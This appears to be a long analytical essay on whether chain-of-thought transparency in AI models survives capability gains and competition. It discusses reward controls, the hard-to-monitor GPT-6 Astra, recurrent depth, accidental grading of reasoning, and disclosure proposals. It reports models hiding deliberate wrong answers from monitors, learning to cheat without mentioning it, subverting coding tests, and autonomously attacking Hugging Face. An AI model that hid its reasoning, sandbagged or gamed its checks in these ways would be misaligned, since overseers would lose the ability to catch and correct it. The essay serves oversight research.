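The final version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include meaningless rewards as a control. If the reward being tested scores each step of a solution, the control must give the same number of scores. Suppose a grader gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The control model could receive the same scores in the order 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2. Their average stays the same, but they no longer show where the solution went wrong. If this model improves just as much, the grader's judgement of individual steps didn't cause the gain.

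Singh and colleagues compared real step scores with shuffled ones by checking the direction of individual training updates. They measured the cosine between what each reward added to an update and an independent estimate of the change that would most improve accuracy. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.84 for the real step reward and −0.01 for the shuffled one, so the real scores contained useful information.

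But the right direction didn't guarantee a better model. When the step reward had a large weight, its cosine stayed above 0.96 throughout training while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. A study therefore has to train a model on the meaningless reward and compare final scores.

Faithfulness rewards need a similar control. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* has the model try again from its first unfaithful sentence. A control could have the model retry the same number of solutions from randomly chosen sentences. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from the second attempt, not from detecting unfaithful reasoning.

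### What 30 problems can show

AIME has 30 problems a year. If a model has a chance p of solving a typical problem, the standard error of its score on n problems is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is about 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A model that would score 50% on an unlimited number of such problems could easily score 41% or 59% on these 30.

A 3-point gain on this test is one extra problem. Suppose a transparent model solves 4 problems that the control misses, and the control solves 3 that the transparent model misses. If the models were equally good, each of these 7 problems would be equally likely to favor either one, so the transparent model would come out ahead on at least 4 of them half the time. If the two models were tested on separate sets of problems, each set would need about 2,200 problems for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error.

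Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running a model at least ten times on small tests, since scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but AIME's 30 problems may still suit one model better than another.

Chance differences between training runs also affect scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares two partial-credit rewards, one of which also rewards good formatting. Over three pairs of runs, adding the formatting reward changed the score by +0.9, +0.9 and −1.0 points. The first pair alone would have suggested a gain. *Why2Speak* had the same problem with its three runs per reward.

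A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs that each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs ≈ 16 × (spread between runs / size of the gain)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 44 runs of each method, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 16. Researchers can use fewer runs if they pair them, giving both methods the same problems in the same order. Singh and colleagues paired their runs and still used 60 pairs to measure a gain of 0.8 points.

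### Transparency scores that track capability

Even when accuracy has really improved, the apparent rise in transparency may be misleading. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many correlate strongly with general capability and training compute. Developers could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Some measures of transparency have the same weakness. The share of faithful steps in *GRACE* depends partly on how well a model reads, and even before training it was higher in the larger models than in the smallest. A method that only improved reading would raise both accuracy and measured faithfulness, making the two seem linked.

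One correction is to subtract the rise in transparency that capability alone would predict. Suppose that, across many models, 10 extra points of accuracy usually come with 5 extra points of transparency. If a method adds 4 points of accuracy and 3 of transparency, capability accounts for 2 of the 3 transparency points and the method for the other 1.

This correction could also hide a real benefit. If transparent reasoning makes models more accurate, transparency and accuracy should rise together, and the correction would subtract that shared rise. A safer measure is one that a model can't improve just by getting better at the task, such as whether its written reasoning shows that it followed a planted hint.

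Emmons and colleagues offer scores for legibility and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores describe a model's ordinary reasoning and complement tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor. But a grader might score a stronger model higher just because it writes better. Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence, so no single score is enough.

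### Failures that nobody publishes

Published results probably overstate the gains, because researchers are more likely to write up a method that worked. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

Suppose 20 teams each try a transparency reward that has no effect, and each comparison has a standard error of 3 points. A team publishes only if it finds a gain of about 5 points or more, which happens by luck 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the average published gain would be about 6 points. Someone who read only that paper would not know about the other 19 attempts.

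The same selection can happen within a study. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* found that a reward for exact answers did worst in all three sets of runs when they were compared at the same point in training. But one run with that reward continued for longer and finished with a slightly higher score than the reward for partial credit and formatting. Choosing the stopping point after seeing the scores could therefore have changed the ranking.

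Writing down predictions in advance makes it harder to report only favorable results. Singh and colleagues predicted where a method for choosing training problems would help, and were right in five of six tests. In the sixth, they expected a gain on a small Llama model but found no significant one, and they reported that too.

### A convincing experiment

To find out whether transparency improves capability, researchers could start from one model and train four versions of it. All four would learn from the same problems and earn rewards for right answers, but they would use the step labels differently:

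| Version | Use of the step labels |
|---|---|
| Informed control | Practice in finding the first error, before the main training |
| Transparent | Rewards for sound steps in plain language |
| Shuffled | The same rewards, in random order |
| Coded | Rewards for sound steps in a code that people can't read |

If the transparent version only matched the informed control, the information in the labels would probably explain the gain. If it also failed to beat the shuffled version, the judgements of individual steps would have added nothing. Beating the coded version would be the most direct evidence that readable reasoning helps. That result would still need careful interpretation, because models learn mostly from human language and may reason worse in a code just because they have had little practice with it.

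All versions should get the same computing budget, measured in tokens and in training time, and that budget should include producing the labels. The researchers would tune each version separately, repeat the training often enough to detect a gain of the size they expect, and use at least two model families. They would also decide in advance when to stop and which comparison counts.

The test problems should be new, either written after the models' training data ends or generated by a program like the one Wu and colleagues used. Researchers should measure transparency with a test that was not used in training and a different judge. For example, they could plant hints or opportunities to cheat, then measure how often a monitor reading the reasoning notices that the model used them.

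Singh and colleagues met many of these conditions, though they measured accuracy, not transparency. They tested their problem-selection method on 1,543 mathematics problems they had not used before, and it still raised accuracy by 0.8 points on one model and 1.1 on another. When they doubled the length of training in a separate study, the method's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, so even a gain that holds on new problems may mean only that the method speeds up learning.

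The runs took 1,468 GPU-hours in total, an average of less than one GPU-hour each, so a careful experiment on small models is feasible. Repeating it on the largest models would be much harder, because even a second full training run takes a lot of compute.

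## Do stronger models become less transparent?

If transparent reasoning and good reasoning have a common cause, making a model more capable by ordinary means should also make its reasoning easier to follow. This seemed roughly true in 2025, but by late 2026 some of the most capable models were getting harder to monitor.

### More thinking, more to read

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 monitorability evaluations covering 24 settings. Some change one detail of a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

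Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and better still when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI could also learn more about a finished answer by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint. Reading the model's new reasoning helped more than reading only its reply.

Longer reasoning usually makes a model more capable too, so in this case capability and transparency rose together. But developers can also raise capability by building a larger model, which does more computation for each token. OpenAI expected larger models to be harder to monitor than equally capable smaller ones, because more of their reasoning can happen internally. In line with this, it found that a small model reasoning at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model reasoning briefly. Whether a stronger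 model is less transparent therefore depends on how developers made it stronger.

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose during the first steps and then changed little. This is reassuring, but two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

### A gift that runs out

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed the same process in two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of each on different kinds of problem, with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. They then measured monitorability, mainly with planted hints. These are the changes in g-mean², averaged over both models:

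| Training problems | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, and with mathematics problems some of it disappeared later. The first column uses the best score from the first 300 steps, which slightly exaggerates the early gain because a peak score is partly luck. Results for individual models could be worse than the averages. For example, training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made its reasoning much harder to monitor on coding questions.

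Problems that require a model to follow detailed instructions helped most. With a final stage of training on such problems, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a model never trained on them. The comparison isn't fully matched, since the first model trained for 1,200 steps and the second for 800.

The gains in monitorability did not track capability. Task performance rose steadily in most of the runs, but it correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the correlation changed sign between models and subjects. In mathematics, for example, the correlation was positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger one.

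The researchers attribute the gains mainly to the models responding more predictably and attending more to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A higher monitorability score can therefore come from steadier behaviour. Similarly, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that unsteady answers lowered their measure of faithfulness.

In these experiments, monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions, which fits poorly with the argument that hard problems force a model to write its reasoning down. Small models may guess on questions beyond their ability, in which case there is little reasoning for the text to show.

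### Running the same layers twice

Recurrent depth gives a model more successive rounds of computation before each token, so it may need to write down fewer intermediate results. The machine-learning author Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that works like this:

1. The model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. These numbers pass through 22 layers, each with its own weights.
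3. The resulting internal state goes back to the first layer and passes through the same 22 layers again.
4. Only then does the model produce the next token.

The model runs each token through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 rounds of computation. Suppose a problem takes 40 successive steps and each layer can do one step per run. With a single run, the model would have to write down an intermediate result after 22 steps, which a monitor could read, but with two runs it could finish all 40 steps before writing anything.

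An ordinary model with 44 different layers would also get 44 rounds, using about the same amount of computation. Looping saves memory and lets a developer add rounds without adding weights. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two runs because a third improved the model too little to justify the extra computation, but ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 rounds per token. Other designs vary the number of loops from token to token.

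Experiments Raschka summarises suggest that looping helps with much the same tasks as a chain of thought. It improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much knowledge the model stored. In a model with an adjustable number of loops, scores on choosing the best ending to a passage stopped improving after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding scores kept improving with more. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper, compared looped and ordinary models with similar computation per token, and estimated that looping cut the training compute needed to reach a given loss by about 7–18%.

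Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI has not officially confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. If so, any recurrence in Astra is modest.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On average across OpenAI's tests, a monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer.

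Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less than Sol. Its chains of thought often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI set both models to medium effort, Astra did worse on almost every test, partly because it wrote much less at that setting. Comparing chains of thought of equal length shows how informative the text is, but comparing the models at the same setting is closer to what a monitor would face in use.

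In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. One test asked health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the information had moved from the reasoning to the answer. Across the tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to flaws in the tests.

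OpenAI also tested whether the models could conceal things when told to. In one test, both models deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and tried to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, the models had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always noticed the secret work.

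These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed to. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol, so a model can behave better while becoming harder to check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra separately. It measured how long a competition mathematics problem could be, in human working time, before the model's success rate without a chain of thought fell to half. AISI and OpenAI each also tested how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase:

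| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Control over the form of the reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first result is a roughly ninefold increase, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models and used more unclear phrases. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra could get past monitors in practice.

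*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argued that reading the chain of thought worked because models needed to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and because they struggled to leave information out even when told to. Astra's results weaken both reasons.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for AISI, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were already weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

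### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI staff mostly attribute the fall to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that it came from "a jump in intelligence" rather than from changes in architecture or from training that directly penalised the reasoning text. His evidence was that models' control over their chain of thought had risen over several generations, along with their ability to reason without one. But successive generations differ in size, data and training methods as well as capability, so this correlation can't show which of these caused the fall.

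Pachocki gave a broader explanation in a passage of his essay *An Alien Mind* quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He wrote that better pre-training had made models much smarter without any written reasoning, and that models had also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Models also now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

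*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability explains only part of the change. It estimates that a model as capable as Astra should manage problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written steps. Astra manages problems more than three times as long as the top of that range, and the post calls the unexplained difference "dark matter". The estimate is one observer's judgement, and leaked test problems could account for some of the difference. Still, other evidence suggests that something unusual happened. OpenAI had found in March 2026 that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during training.

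Recurrent depth is the possible cause that drew the most attention. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called Astra's apparent ability to do hard mathematics "entirely in its head" extremely concerning. Raschka doubts that looping is the main cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so its reasoning is shorter whatever its architecture. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and few people would call Sol opaque for that reason.

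This is a good explanation of why shorter reasoning needn't be a sign of concealment, but a monitor still has less to read. The explanation also doesn't cover the health test, where Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at the same length.

Training data could matter too. Recent web text contains many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that models may learn from these discussions that someone is reading their reasoning. Nobody has published a test of how much this affected Astra.

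Some part of training may also have rewarded or penalised the reasoning text by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a small experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. When the grader could see the model's thoughts, the share of cheating that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see them, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The second run is close to a matched control, and the result supports Baker and colleagues' warning about training on the reasoning text.

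OpenAI says it put no direct pressure of this kind on Astra, though it had graded the reasoning of some earlier models by mistake. OpenAI concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly convincing, and its author said the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

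Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026. If capability alone determined this control, an older and weaker model shouldn't have the most. One commenter replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusual in other ways, so it may not be representative of models in general.

To settle the dispute, OpenAI could train smaller versions of Astra with and without each suspected cause. Outsiders can't run that experiment, and OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off.

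### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) partly addresses this question by examining two warning signs: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what the chain contains. Better pre-training and some changes in architecture increased how much models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over its contents.

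Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. Pre-training is a large part of what people mean by greater capability, but architecture and training data also had effects. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

The study measures the quality of pre-training by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

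perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A month later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathered evidence that a model's perplexity after pre-training correlates strongly with what it can later do without written reasoning. Changes in architecture can add to the effect. Draganover asks all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

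A likely explanation is that human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. For example, a web page may contain only "17 × 24 = 408". A model has to do the multiplication within one forward pass to give "408" a high probability. As it gets better at predicting such text, it can work out more without writing the steps down.

The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. Comparing perplexity between developers' models also requires care, since it depends on the test text and on how each model divides that text into tokens. But if the relationship is causal, it is a serious problem for the view that capability and transparency go together. Pre-training improves a model's predictions, so the most basic way of improving a language model would also reduce its need to show its reasoning.

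### When a task stops needing text

Astra's results are consistent with the serial-computation argument, but Astra can solve longer problems than Sol before it needs to write out steps. Suppose a monitor is looking for signs of a plan that would take a skilled person 20 minutes to work out. If planning were like competition mathematics, Sol would usually have to write out part of the plan, while Astra might not. Both models would still need to write out steps for a plan that would take the person several hours.

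A model that loops through its layers a fixed number of times has a fixed depth, so the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal proved also apply to it. It still needs a chain of thought for long enough problems of certain kinds. Those limits wouldn't apply to a model that could keep looping for as long as a problem required, and such a model could do a long calculation entirely in its internal state.

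OpenAI's secret mathematics test fits this account, because whenever the hidden problem was too long for Astra to solve without writing, monitors noticed. From this and similar results, OpenAI inferred that the risk of Astra escaping notice may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is too reassuring, because a model may need to write for only part of a task, and that part may not be the one a monitor is looking for.

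Models could keep the propensity to think out loud that Korbak and colleagues described even after they no longer need to. Asking them to may not be enough, since Astra became less monitorable when OpenAI told it to, but did not become more monitorable when told to. Training may work better. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through compressed reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. This kind of training could keep a model writing useful text on tasks it could do silently, but later training for speed or accuracy would not specifically reward the habit.

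## Will developers keep transparency under competition?

OpenAI hoped in 2023 that a negative alignment tax would lead more developers to adopt process supervision. A higher score is a good reason to try a transparent method, but it keeps a developer using the method only if the method beats the best opaque alternative, not just the model the developer started with, and if removing the part that people can read also removes the gain.

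### When a gain protects transparency

Suppose a model scores 70 on a benchmark, and its developer can improve it in three ways:

| Method | Score | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 73 | Yes |
| Opaque | 75 | No |
| Stripped (the transparent method without its readable part) | 73 | No |

The transparent method has an alignment tax of 70 − 73 = −3 relative to the original model and 75 − 73 = 2 relative to the opaque method. The tax of 2 is the one that matters for competition, because customers compare a company's new model with its rivals' models.

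Because the stripped method performs as well as the transparent one, competition no longer protects transparency. If writing out readable steps makes each answer 20% more expensive, a developer can save that money by dropping them and still keep the full 3-point gain.

A developer can sometimes use both the transparent and the opaque method, which would give a score of 78 if their gains added up. But an opaque method may also leave less of the model's work readable. Recurrent depth, for example, lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything.

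The three views of why transparent methods raise scores lead to different predictions for this test. If transparency itself improves performance, removing the readable part would lose the 3 points, so the stripped method can't work. The opaque method could still score higher, because readable reasoning may help without being the most effective thing a developer can add.

If transparency improves capability because of something supplied along with it, developers lose that reason to keep models transparent once they can supply the same thing another way. Singh and colleagues got a small gain per update from step scores that software computed without reading the steps, and developers largely moved to rewarding answers once programs could check those answers. On this view, readable reasoning should last longest in tasks such as proofs in ordinary language, where the same information is hard to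 get any other way.

If transparency generally reduces capability, a well-developed opaque method will win, and a developer that wants to stay transparent has to accept a less capable model, a loss called the monitorability tax. Developers sometimes accept a small loss. DeepSeek kept its reward for reasoning in one language, even though the reward slightly lowered coding scores, because people preferred the readable text.

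On all three views, a benchmark gain therefore does little to protect transparency. Whether developers keep their models transparent depends more on the other benefits they get from transparency and on what others require of them.

### The reaction to Astra

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. According to TNW, they also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. The group included academics, government scientists, and researchers from OpenAI (among them its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki), Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. But they couldn't commit their employers to anything by signing the paper.

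The first big public test came in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Fortune*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless".

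Several other experts worried less about Astra than about competitors, who they feared would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

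Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that any future difficulty would not depend on changes in architecture. He and colleagues at OpenAI also said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra wrote out less of its reasoning than earlier models, but the company had not intended this.

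In a longer statement a few days later, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and acknowledged that the company could rely on it less and less. The essay doesn't mention recurrent depth as a cause of this decline. Pachocki hoped to improve monitorability, partly by training monitors that can also see a model's internal state.

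OpenAI's defence of Astra's particular design is fairly good. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a looped model doesn't build up an unlimited hidden state over a whole task, and that extra loops on the same token presumably stop helping at some point. OpenAI probably set the number of loops below that point. The post still describes the design as a step towards opaque reasoning.

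The defence is a weaker answer to the worry about precedent, because OpenAI's restraint doesn't bind other developers. The technique is also tempting because it could cut computing costs. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a much larger saving than the 7–18% of training compute estimated in *SMELT*. Even a 10% saving would be worth $100 million to a company that spends $1 billion on computing.

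A simple model shows how this could become a race to the bottom. Suppose being able to monitor its model is worth 3 to a developer. If only one of two rivals switches to an opaque design, that rival gains 4 in business and the other loses 4. These are one developer's payoffs:

| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 3 | −1 |
| Go opaque | 4 | 0 |

A developer gains 1 more by going opaque than by staying readable, whatever its rival does. If both go opaque for this reason, each ends up with 0, whereas each would get 3 if both stayed readable. A penalty of more than 1 for going opaque would reverse the choice, as long as someone could detect the switch. Both would also stay readable if monitoring were worth more than 4.

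The real payoffs are unknown, and real companies can also negotiate. Mills reports that OpenAI was talking to outside organizations about possible standards.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers can also lose transparency without deciding to give it up. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026, it built an automated system to check its training runs and found that some had not followed this policy.

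OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and said it was improving its processes.

Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores the graders gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

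The review also describes how harm could escape these tests. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down. The share of all attempts affected would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had made the models hide anything of this kind.

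Whether 15 in a million attempts is enough to matter depends on the size of the training run. In a run of a billion attempts, it would be 15,000. OpenAI didn't report the size because it is commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called it the most important missing fact. OpenAI also ran experiments on grading the reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more attempts than the accidents had in any released model, and several properties of the text still didn't change. But a habit of mentioning bad intentions might disappear faster than the properties OpenAI tested.

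The reviewer found OpenAI's case reasonable if readers trust the company to have shared everything important, but "absolutely not convincing" if they suspect it of selecting favorable evidence. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading chains of thought, so protecting them hadn't been a top priority. The post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI's scan later showed that it hadn't fully done so, which outsiders had no way of knowing.

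Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of what such training can do. It describes the small training run, not part of any production model, in which the share of unmentioned cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the passage Cheng quotes, features of solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common during training, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common.

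If those features track the amount of cheating, 100 cheats at the start would become 126 by the end. A monitor reading the thoughts could have seen 89 of the first 100, but only 80 of the later 126. It would report a tenth fewer cheats even though cheating had risen by about a quarter. Developers under pressure to release a model could easily take that drop as progress.

### What a developer gets from readable reasoning

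Readable reasoning has commercial value even when it doesn't improve a benchmark score, most clearly because it helps developers find faults. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a monitor read a coding agent's reasoning and actions while the agent tried to make a program pass its tests. The agent discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training environments, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

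A company that doesn't notice such a trick can use a lot of computing power teaching a model to cheat when it meant to teach programming. Catching the trick early can lead to a better model, much as readable models helped Rudin's team get better data on the power grid.

Companies also need to be able to investigate incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wildeford told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Mills cites a researcher who concluded from the incident that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without help from other AI. This may slightly weaken the case for plain language, since an AI monitor might be able to follow text that a person can't.

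Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If so, a developer that can read its model's reasoning could safely go faster than one that can't, which would give it a strong reason to accept the tax. But this works only if developers hold back models they can't monitor, and a company willing to release a model it doesn't understand would not be limited in this way.

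Customers' trust is a weaker incentive, because most customers can't see what they would be paying for. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since o1-preview. Pachocki explains that the company did this mainly to avoid having to supervise the text, and secondarily to stop rivals from training their own models on it. A buyer therefore can't easily tell a model with informative reasoning from one without. Buyers do notice price, and Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

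Some customers are legally required to have explanations, such as the insurance companies for which Kenny and Shah designed their classifier. Such a company might accept a less accurate model because it can't legally use a more accurate one that lacks explanations. That could preserve demand for transparent models in insurance without affecting the design of the largest general models.

Legal liability could encourage or discourage transparency. A developer that may have to pay for damage done by its agents has a reason to monitor them closely. But a readable record can also show that an agent's plan was visible beforehand and that nobody acted on it. Companies might then prefer to keep fewer records, unless courts counted missing evidence against them.

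### Proposals for disclosure

In the race-to-the-bottom example, a penalty for going opaque works only if someone can detect the switch. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, is mainly an attempt to make that possible. It asks companies to do three things:

- report, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning or hidden communication between models their architectures allow
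- share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own tests
- publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they will trade performance against monitorability

The proposed measure for the architecture is "opaque serial depth", which is how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing any of it down. The idea comes from Google DeepMind researchers, and Redwood Research has turned it into a more specific procedure. In a simplified version that counts only layers, a model that runs each token once through 50 layers has a depth of 50, and one that runs it through the same layers three times has a depth of 150. A company could report its model's depth as, for example, three times that of a known open model, without revealing the number of layers.

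Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's already has nearly this form. The proposal would add outside verification. Redwood Research suggests that verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so they wouldn't need to see the architecture.

The reports would cover released models and internal prototypes that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include prototypes because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has built a product around it.

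In the monitorability tests, testers would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measure how often it completed the secret task without being caught. They would first tell the model to avoid the monitor, then improve the instructions, then train the model to hide. The training step matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the easier versions of the test.

The most obvious objection is that these reports would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts this drawback but argues that the public interest outweighs it. Disclosure could also backfire, because if a report showed that a leading company had benefited from deeper loops, its rivals would know what to try next.

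Depth is also an incomplete measure. As the proposal acknowledges, models could pass each other parts of their internal state, which would allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems about nine times as long as Sol could, despite its modest depth. A limit on depth alone might have allowed most of that change.

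The proposal also includes a measure that would probably have caught it. Companies could compare how much a new method improves a model's performance without a chain of thought with how much it improves performance overall. If performance without a chain of thought rose much more than past progress would predict, outsiders would know to look more closely.

### Legal duties

A voluntary scheme does little to constrain the developer most likely to abandon transparency, since that developer can decline to join. Pachocki therefore wants companies' own safety commitments to become widely mandated standards that a developer must meet before it continues. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also listed five things that AI legislation should include.

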